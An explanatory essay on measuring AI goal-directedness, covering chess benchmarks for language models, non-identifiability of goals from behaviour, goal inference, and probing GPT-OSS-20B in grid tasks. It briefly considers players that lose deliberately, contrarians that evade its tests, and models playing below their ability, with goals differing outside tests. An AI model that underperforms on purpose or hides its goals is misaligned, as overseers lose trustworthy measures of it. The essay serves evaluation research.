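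Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only indirectly. A model that repeats the same wrong answer to a science question probably has a false belief, not a different objective. The team also believes its tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between the training objective and the intended one, and expects bias to dominate where such a mismatch exists. The tasks therefore offered little opportunity to observe a model pursuing a different goal.

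Scattered moves can also serve a consistent goal. Suppose the best move in the position with 30 legal moves is a capture. The pacifist never plays it and spreads its choices over the 26 quiet moves. Its error-incoherence is 0.48, almost the same as the random mover's 0.5, but it never captures, while the random mover captures 13% of the time. An observer who suspects a particular goal should measure scatter in the outcome that matters to that goal as well as in the moves.

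### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Knowing what a player does in every situation is not enough to determine its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a player into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the player's skill, biases and mistakes, but an observer sees only the policy.

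Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Three peculiar explanations therefore fit every player:

- The player has no preferences, and its planner simply lists its moves.
- The player values making exactly the moves it makes, and its planner picks the most valued move.
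- The player values making any move except those it makes, and its planner picks the least valued move.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the three peculiar ones, though it would normally eliminate such constructions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Applying a correct explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so no correct explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. An explanation that correctly describes a person's biases and aims is probably longer.

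Reversing both the player's goal and how it pursues that goal is equally simple. Two extra minus signs turn a champion who wants to win into a perfect contrarian who wants to lose.

The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. A language could have a one-character name for the correct explanation, which would make that explanation the shortest. They argue that no reasonable language would do this, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The first theorem does not depend on the choice of language, and its conclusion is harder to avoid. An observer has to assume something about the planner or the goal that the behaviour does not establish.

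The necessary assumptions may be modest. MEG assumes that the planner is soft-optimal and that the goal concerns chosen outcomes, which excludes the goal of making exactly these moves. Under these assumptions, the explanation without preferences becomes the uniform policy. The reversed explanation remains as a negative β, but assuming that players do no worse than chance at their own goals rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share such assumptions.

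### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

The choice of planner matters most when a player makes one disastrous mistake. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a maze with gems, keys and locked doors. The agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It uses its only key to get closer, instead of first collecting both keys it needs, and can no longer reach the gem.

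Suppose the observer initially considers a red gem and a blue gem equally likely to be the goal (the figures here are invented). Under a model that adds noise to each move, an agent that wants the blue gem has only a 1% chance of making this mistake, because the move makes success impossible. If an agent that wants the red gem has a 5% chance of making the same move, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of red. But suppose half of all agents that want the blue gem make this move because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice the second door. The move then has a probability of at least 50% for blue, against 5% for red, so the odds are at least 10 to 1 in favour of blue.

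Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build this kind of limited planning into their model. The agent:

1. Draws a random limit on how many situations it will examine.
2. Searches for a plan, choosing which situation to examine next with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). Here f is the cost so far plus the estimated cost of reaching the goal, and γ is the amount of noise.
3. Carries out the partial plan that the search produced.
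4. Plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

The formula in step 2 resembles a soft-optimal policy, but the randomness affects the agent's thinking instead of each move directly. One short search can therefore produce several purposeful steps in the wrong direction.

To infer the goal, the observer's program keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that match what the agent does and replaces unlikely ones. It extends the plans only when the agent's progress requires it, so it doesn't have to work out the best plan for every goal in advance. In tests on a range of planning problems, the method was more accurate than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals by assuming that the agent's choices of action are noisy. It also often needed orders of magnitude less computation.

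The observer can tell noise from a different goal by assuming that the agent always searches *towards* its goal, which rules out an agent that always acts against it. The observer must also list the possible goals, and if the real one is missing, another will usually fit best. But the same limits on search apply to every goal, so the observer cannot invent a special weakness to make a favourite explanation fit.

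A similar test would work in chess. Stockfish rated Vladimir Kramnik's losing capture in 2008 as good until its search reached depth 15, so a player who wanted to win and looked 12 half-moves ahead could easily have chosen it. An observer could use separate puzzles to estimate how far ahead a player sees, then calculate MEG using engine values from that depth. If the goal of winning predicts the player's moves much better with those values than with values from deeper searches, short-sightedness explains the mistakes better than a different goal does. The observer should test the rival goals at the same depth.

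### Changing the goals, the rules and the opponents

The observer should write down the rival goals before scoring any moves. Testing more goals makes it more likely that one will fit by accident. With 20 goals instead of one, the 5% threshold for the total score should rise from 1.92 nats to about 4.6. If the observer thinks of a new goal while looking at the games, only new games can test it properly.

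For example, to tell whether a player is trying to win or to avoid captures, the observer could use some positions where the only winning move is a capture and others where every capture loses. A player trying to win should capture only in the first kind, while a pacifist should avoid capturing in both.

Changing the rules can separate goals that agree under the ordinary ones. Suppose the observer announces that the player who gets checkmated now wins:

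| Player | Ordinary rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | Tries to give checkmate | Tries to get checkmated |
| Wants to lose | Tries to get checkmated | Tries to give checkmate |
| Wants to give pieces away | Gives pieces away | Gives pieces away |
| Random mover | Moves at random | Moves at random |

The player must understand the new rule, so the observer should first ask it to identify the winner in some finished positions. An engine that cannot receive the announcement will continue as before, whatever its goal. A perfect contrarian that wants to lose would behave like the first player in both columns, so this test cannot detect it either.

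Changing the opponents helps when the player's goal may depend on the opponent. A grandmaster might lose deliberately only to a friend, in which case the blunders would cluster in games against that friend. The observer can test this by having the friend and other players of similar strength play under false names. If the grandmaster still blunders against the friend, the grandmaster may have recognised the friend's style or may find that style difficult. If the blunders instead occur against whoever uses the friend's name, the difficulty of the opponent's moves cannot explain them.

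## Applying the measures to AI systems

A person who loses a chess game has nearly always been outplayed, but a language model can also lose because it wrote its move in the wrong format or chose an illegal move. These losses count the same as checkmate in a table of results, but they are weak evidence about whether the model was trying to win.

### Language models against a random mover

LLM Chess, a project by the independent researcher Maxim Saplin, began by matching language models against an opponent that played random moves. According to LLM Chess, models in 2024 struggled with basic instructions and often invented illegal moves. By 2025, the best models beat the random mover so consistently that the project added a chess engine as a stronger opponent.

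In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the model plays Black against the random mover. Each turn is a new conversation that leaves out the earlier moves. The model can view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses the game if it gives three invalid replies in a row or uses up ten exchanges without moving. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw.

The score is the usual average over all games. A random mover playing Black would score close to 50%, since the two sides would differ only in who moves first. These are some of the results:

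| Model | Score | Games ending in checkmate | Games forfeited through invalid replies | Games drawn at the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini (low reasoning) | 71% | 45% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4 32K | 48% | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 23% | 58% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 10% | 55% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 1% | 96% | 3% |

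Only models trained to reason before answering scored above 50%. Another 35 models scored zero because they never finished a game.

The model o3 won all 48 of its games, which is good evidence that its moves serve the goal of winning, since a random mover would almost never do that. GPT-4 32K's results are harder to interpret because it drew 32 games, lost one and won none, about what a random mover would do. It may have been trying to win without knowing how, trying only not to lose, or choosing moves for reasons unrelated to the result.

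The instructions make this ambiguity worse. They describe the model as a professional chess player and request a move, but they do not include an instruction to win or mention the 100-move limit. Winning is therefore the observer's hypothesis about the model's objective. Repeating the games with an explicit instruction to win would be an easy way to test whether the omission matters.

Kolasani and colleagues also had Stockfish judge some models' moves. GPT-4.1-mini found the best move 4.1% of the time, and o4-mini with medium reasoning found it 19.5% of the time. A player choosing at random from 30 legal moves, only one of them best, would pick the best move 3.3% of the time, so GPT-4.1-mini was probably close to chance on this measure.

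The same models blundered on 31.3% and 4.2% of their moves. These rates cannot be converted into avoidance factors because Kolasani and colleagues do not report how often a random mover would have blundered in the same positions. They cite Lichess but define a blunder as a loss of 30 percentage points in winning chances, twice the drop that Lichess's formula requires. In an equal position, a move counts as a blunder only if it loses at least about 3.8 pawns' worth of advantage.

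### When the format decides the game

DeepSeek-R1 scored 32%, well below the random mover's 50%. It forfeited 18 of its 31 games. In the other 13, it won seven and drew six, for a score of 77%. These finished games may be an easier sample, because a short game offers fewer chances to forfeit, but the model lost none of them, so it was clearly not trying to lose.

The random mover has an unfair advantage because a program picks its moves from a list of legal moves, so it can never forfeit. A fairer baseline would forfeit as often as the model does. A random mover that forfeited 58% of its games and scored 50% in the rest would score 21% overall, below DeepSeek-R1's 32%.

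Even a small error rate adds up over a long game. A model with a 1% chance of forfeiting on each move will forfeit 33% of 40-move games and 63% of 100-move games. A model that wins slowly will therefore score worse than one that has the same error rate but wins quickly.

Kolasani and colleagues tried to fix the formatting errors by combining models. DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini each proposed a reply, and another GPT-4.1 model wrote the final one. The combination finished every game and scored 63%. The GPT-4.1 models had scored 44% and 30% on their own, so DeepSeek-R1 probably contributed chess ability that its invalid replies had hidden.

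The format can also affect the quality of play even when the model makes no invalid replies. o4-mini with low reasoning never forfeited under the standard protocol, yet its score rose from 73% to 97% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves and the model only had to choose a move. Grok 3 Mini improved less, from 62% to 72%. When Kolasani and colleagues withheld the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63% to 37%, while o4-mini's fell from 95% to 87%.

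Unless a model loses on the board, a score below 50% is not evidence that it has a goal other than winning. The 35 models that never finished a game therefore provide no such evidence. Either they could not follow the protocol or they could but did not, and distinguishing between the two requires the tests for ability and effort described earlier.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

To rate the stronger models, Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill levels that correspond roughly to ratings on Chess.com. The best model they rated, o3 with low reasoning, reached 758. The random mover's rating was −122, based on 1,000 games against each of the four lowest levels. That is far below its rating of 477 in Murphy's tournament, which used a different pool of players.

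The gap of 880 points is large, but a single rating describes o3 poorly. A rating of 758 predicts that o3, playing Black, will score 94% against level 1 and 46% against level 5. It scored 82% and 72% over about 33 games at each level, so both predictions are wrong by about three standard errors. The engine's levels may differ less against o3 than their labels suggest, or o3 may make mistakes that even a weak opponent can exploit.

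Ratings from 2026 vary even more between lists. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* fixes the random mover at 400 and puts GPT-5.5 at 464 with medium reasoning (range 348 to 580) and 378 with high reasoning (range 258 to 498). Both ranges include the random mover's rating. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Gemini 3.1 Pro led another list in April 2026 with 1869. LLM Chess' *Leaderboard* warns against comparing ratings across pools.

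The random mover on the same list probably won most of its games because its opponents forfeited, so it would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.5 chooses moves only about as well as a random mover. The random mover's record is 1458-485-60, which presumably means wins, losses and draws, but random movers seldom give checkmate. chessbenchllm allows one retry after an illegal move and counts a second illegal move as a loss.

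How often a model forfeits depends heavily on whether that rule counts any two illegal moves in a game or only two in a row on the same turn. The list appears to show that 97.2% of GPT-5.5's moves with high reasoning were legal. If its errors were independent, it would make at least two illegal moves in about 31% of 40-move games, but two in a row on the same turn in only about 3%.

ChessBench (2026) gives some support to this explanation. The website argues that language models fail to keep track of the board, which would limit their ability whatever their goal. It scores models on board coherence, where any person who knows the rules would get about 1. The three highest scores were 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5 and 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

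Puzzles can measure a model's chess ability with less interference from the format, because each puzzle requires only one move. Epoch AI also gave a sample of its chess puzzles to people, most of whom had US ratings between 1700 and 2400. The two best solved 75%. A model's results on such puzzles could help estimate its best possible play, which is used in the denominator of GD.

### Reproducing weak play

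Language models first learn to predict text, which includes many chess games by weak players. If a game has been full of bad moves so far, the most accurate prediction may be another bad move. A model that plays the predicted move will then play worse than it can, and its results alone will make it seem less able than it is.

In 2024, Adam Karvonen studied a small model that had learned only to predict the next character in records of chess games. He could estimate the players' skill from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When he began games with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from about 70% to 17%. Adding a pattern of activations associated with strong players raised the win rate to about 43%. Some of the drop was therefore not a loss of ability, and the rest may have come from the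 unfamiliar positions.

Training data matters more here than the type of model. Without searching ahead, a similar kind of network trained on Stockfish's evaluations instead of human moves reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people.

An imitator also appears to have the same goals as the people it imitates. If it reproduces the play of the amateurs in Anderson and colleagues' study, whose avoidance factor was 15, the goal of winning will predict its moves as well as it predicts theirs. Its MEG will measure this correctly, but the goal of playing as those amateurs would may predict its moves better.

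An observer can test whether a model is trying to win or imitating the players by giving it the same positions with different game histories. A model trying to win should choose equally good moves whether the history is a beginners' game or a grandmasters' game. An imitator should play worse after the beginners' game. In 200 positions with a blunder share of 0.5, it would blunder about 13 times instead of twice if its avoidance factor fell from 100 to 15.

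If the imitator plays its best after the grandmasters' game, its GD after the beginners' game would be 0.89 in those positions and 0.64 in positions with a blunder share of 0.9. Dangerous positions are therefore better for detecting imitation, as they are for estimating an avoidance factor.

In a related test run for another purpose, Kolasani and colleagues showed two reasoning models the earlier moves of each game, half of which the random mover had played. The blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 1.6% for o4-mini and from 9.1% to 3.5% for Grok 3 Mini. If imitation were the main cause of their weak play, seeing the random moves should have made it worse.

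This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each setting had only 30 games, and o4-mini's score rose by just three percentage points despite the large drop in blunders. Both models had received further training to solve problems, so the result may not hold for a model that only continues game records.

### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid

Chess is so difficult that a player's limited ability can make it hard to identify almost any goal. Arghal and colleagues gave an easier task to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model. OpenAI released its weights, so researchers can examine its internal workings. The model saw a square grid written as text and had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, moving up, down, left or right.

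The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side. Wall density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops) in steps of 0.2. For each of the 30 combinations, Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run when it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path.

The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. A random mover would choose an optimal move 25% of the time in mazes, so the formula used earlier for blunders gives an MEG of 0.38 nats per move there. The goal therefore predicts the model's moves much better than chance even in mazes, where the model did worst.

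Arghal and colleagues also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's policy and an optimal policy that chooses among all the best moves with equal probability. This divergence averages how far each policy is from the midpoint between them. It is 0 when the policies are identical and 0.69 nats when they never choose the same move. The divergence grew as the grids became larger and denser.

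The divergence can be misleading when several moves are equally good. Suppose the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, so two of the four moves are optimal. A player who always goes right first never makes a mistake, but its divergence from the optimal policy is 0.22 nats, the same as a random mover's. Accuracy distinguishes them, at 100% and 50%. The divergence is more useful in mazes, where there is only one best move.

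Reflecting a grid, rotating it, transposing it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference, which is evidence against a simple preference for one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key it needed and reached the goal in every run.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. This behavior would not have been visible in the standard task. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. A model with no preference would be expected to do so about 50% of the time, although Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took that route when the key was absent. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

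The model's success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the key seems to have affected the model's route without clearly affecting its success. The results support the claim that reaching the goal predicts most of the model's moves and collecting keys predicts some of the rest, but they do not show whether the model would pursue either goal outside such grids.

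### What the probes add

A player that represents the grid incorrectly may make bad moves even while fully pursuing its goal. Arghal and colleagues looked for such errors with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read information from a model's activations. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square contained a wall, open space, the goal or the agent.

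The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually found the general area of the goal and the agent but marked many neighbouring squares as well. Its top prediction for either location was off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest grids. It recovered the walls in less detail.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would be optimal if the probe's map were correct. The last column below shows what share of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the map.

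| Wall density | Optimal in the real grid | Optimal on the probe's map | Errors that were optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No errors |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

They conclude that many errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. They do not report how many errors would fit the map by chance, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. When there is a single best move, three of the four moves are wrong, so a randomly chosen error will match a map with one best move at most a third of the time, and a map with two at most two-thirds of the time. The figures for densities of 0.2 and 0.4 exceed both limits, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The figures for denser grids lie between the two limits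 and are harder to interpret.

A simple rule could also produce the pattern. If the model heads towards the goal and ignores walls, its errors will look correct on any map that leaves out walls. An observer could test this by removing some walls at random from the real grid, then comparing how many of the errors that grid and the probe's map each explain. The probe's map should explain more if it captures what the model has represented.

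Over all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices better than the probe's map did, averaging 86.9% across grid sizes against the map's 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to the map reducing a blurred picture to one location for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidate locations, the map predicted more moves than the real grid. But each additional candidate can make more moves count as optimal, so this improvement should also be compared with chance.

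Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for uniform guessing.

Uniform guessing is too weak a baseline for the longer sequences, because a player crossing a grid often keeps moving in the same direction. If each move had a 70% chance of repeating the last one, a guesser who picked a direction at random and stuck to it would get all five moves right 6% of the time. A probe trained without the activations would be a fairer comparison.

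Finally, Arghal and colleagues tested whether the activations affect the model's choices. They replaced activations from one grid with those from another in which the goal or the agent had moved. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them at every layer did. The information that controls the moves seems to be spread over many layers, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the particular map the probe found.

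The probes add evidence about the model's beliefs, which can make sense of an error that seems aimless. The observer supplied the goal when calculating which moves were optimal on the map, so the probes do not identify a goal inside the model.

### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Their argument rests partly on the problem of granularity described earlier. A goal can also be ambiguous. For example, if a player wants to obtain the cheese, it is unclear whether a legal right to it would satisfy the player. The observer has to settle such questions before calculating a score, and different answers can give different scores.

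The observer also has to choose a model of the situation. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the model leaves out other players who respond to the one being measured, a failure to measure a goal may be due to the model rather than the player.

These choices remain even when we look inside the player. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A player's goal may also depend partly on things outside the player. A mouse can learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow, and an astronaut can travel towards Venus while thinking of it as the Evening Star.

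To illustrate the difficulty, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence for their general conclusion, because reordering an ordinary network's internal units changes its weights but not what it computes, which makes it hard to identify a task from raw weights. Arghal and colleagues' probes used activations instead and did better than chance, although they decoded locations and moves rather than goals.

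Researchers who follow Dennett consider it justified to ascribe a goal to a player when doing so helps predict the player's behavior. Several different goals may be equally useful for prediction, so these researchers cannot treat the resulting score as the amount of some hidden property in the player.

The measures are still useful even though they depend on the observer's choice of hypothesis. Once an observer has stated the goal, the possible actions and the outcomes that count, anyone can check how well the goal predicts new moves, and the observer doesn't decide the result. Elo ratings are similar. They depend on a pool of players, but their predictions within that pool can turn out wrong.

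Granularity also harms prediction less than it seems to. If two goals call for the same moves in every situation the observer cares about, choosing between them will not change any prediction that matters. But nobody can list every situation an AI system will face, and two goals that call for the same moves in every test may call for different ones later.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sympathetic to this practical view. They do not think the measures are fundamentally misguided, but they want researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. Their own proposal is to watch many agents interact in realistic simulations without first assigning them goals. They acknowledge that this also has a weakness, because people may later use the systems in ways that differ from those simulated.

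### A reporting checklist

A report on an AI system's goal-directedness should contain at least the following information.

1. The objective, including how it treats draws, partial success and speed. The report should distinguish what the prompt asked for from what the observer scored. In LLM Chess, the prompt asks for a move and the observer scores wins.

2. The baseline and its result in the same situations. If the system can forfeit through invalid replies and the random mover cannot, the report should give the score with and without forfeited games, as well as the exact rule for forfeiting.

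3. The situations and how the observer chose them. Epoch AI found that models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on average on the puzzles it gave to people than on its full set. Comparing people's results on the sample with a model's results on the full set would therefore flatter the model.

4. The full prompt, the tools, the amount of reasoning and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. If a model chooses its move directly, without reasoning first, an avoidance factor of c at temperature 1 becomes c^(1/T) at temperature T. A factor of 2 becomes 10.1 at 0.3, the usual setting in LLM Chess, and 2.7 at 0.7, the setting that Arghal and colleagues used. The fitted β rises in the same proportion as 1/T, although the model has not changed. For a reasoning model, the observer has to measure the effect by repeating the test at several temperatures.

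5. The rival goals and simple rules that the observer tested, and which of them the observer chose before seeing the results. For a chess model, these should include avoiding defeat, imitating the earlier play and choosing any legal move. For a model in a grid, they should include heading straight for the goal and collecting objects.

6. The uncertainty, with the number of independent games or grids. Thirty games give a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so a score of 60% is not clear evidence of doing better than a random mover. A thousand moves from ten grids do not count as a thousand independent tests, because a model that misreads one grid may make the same error many times.
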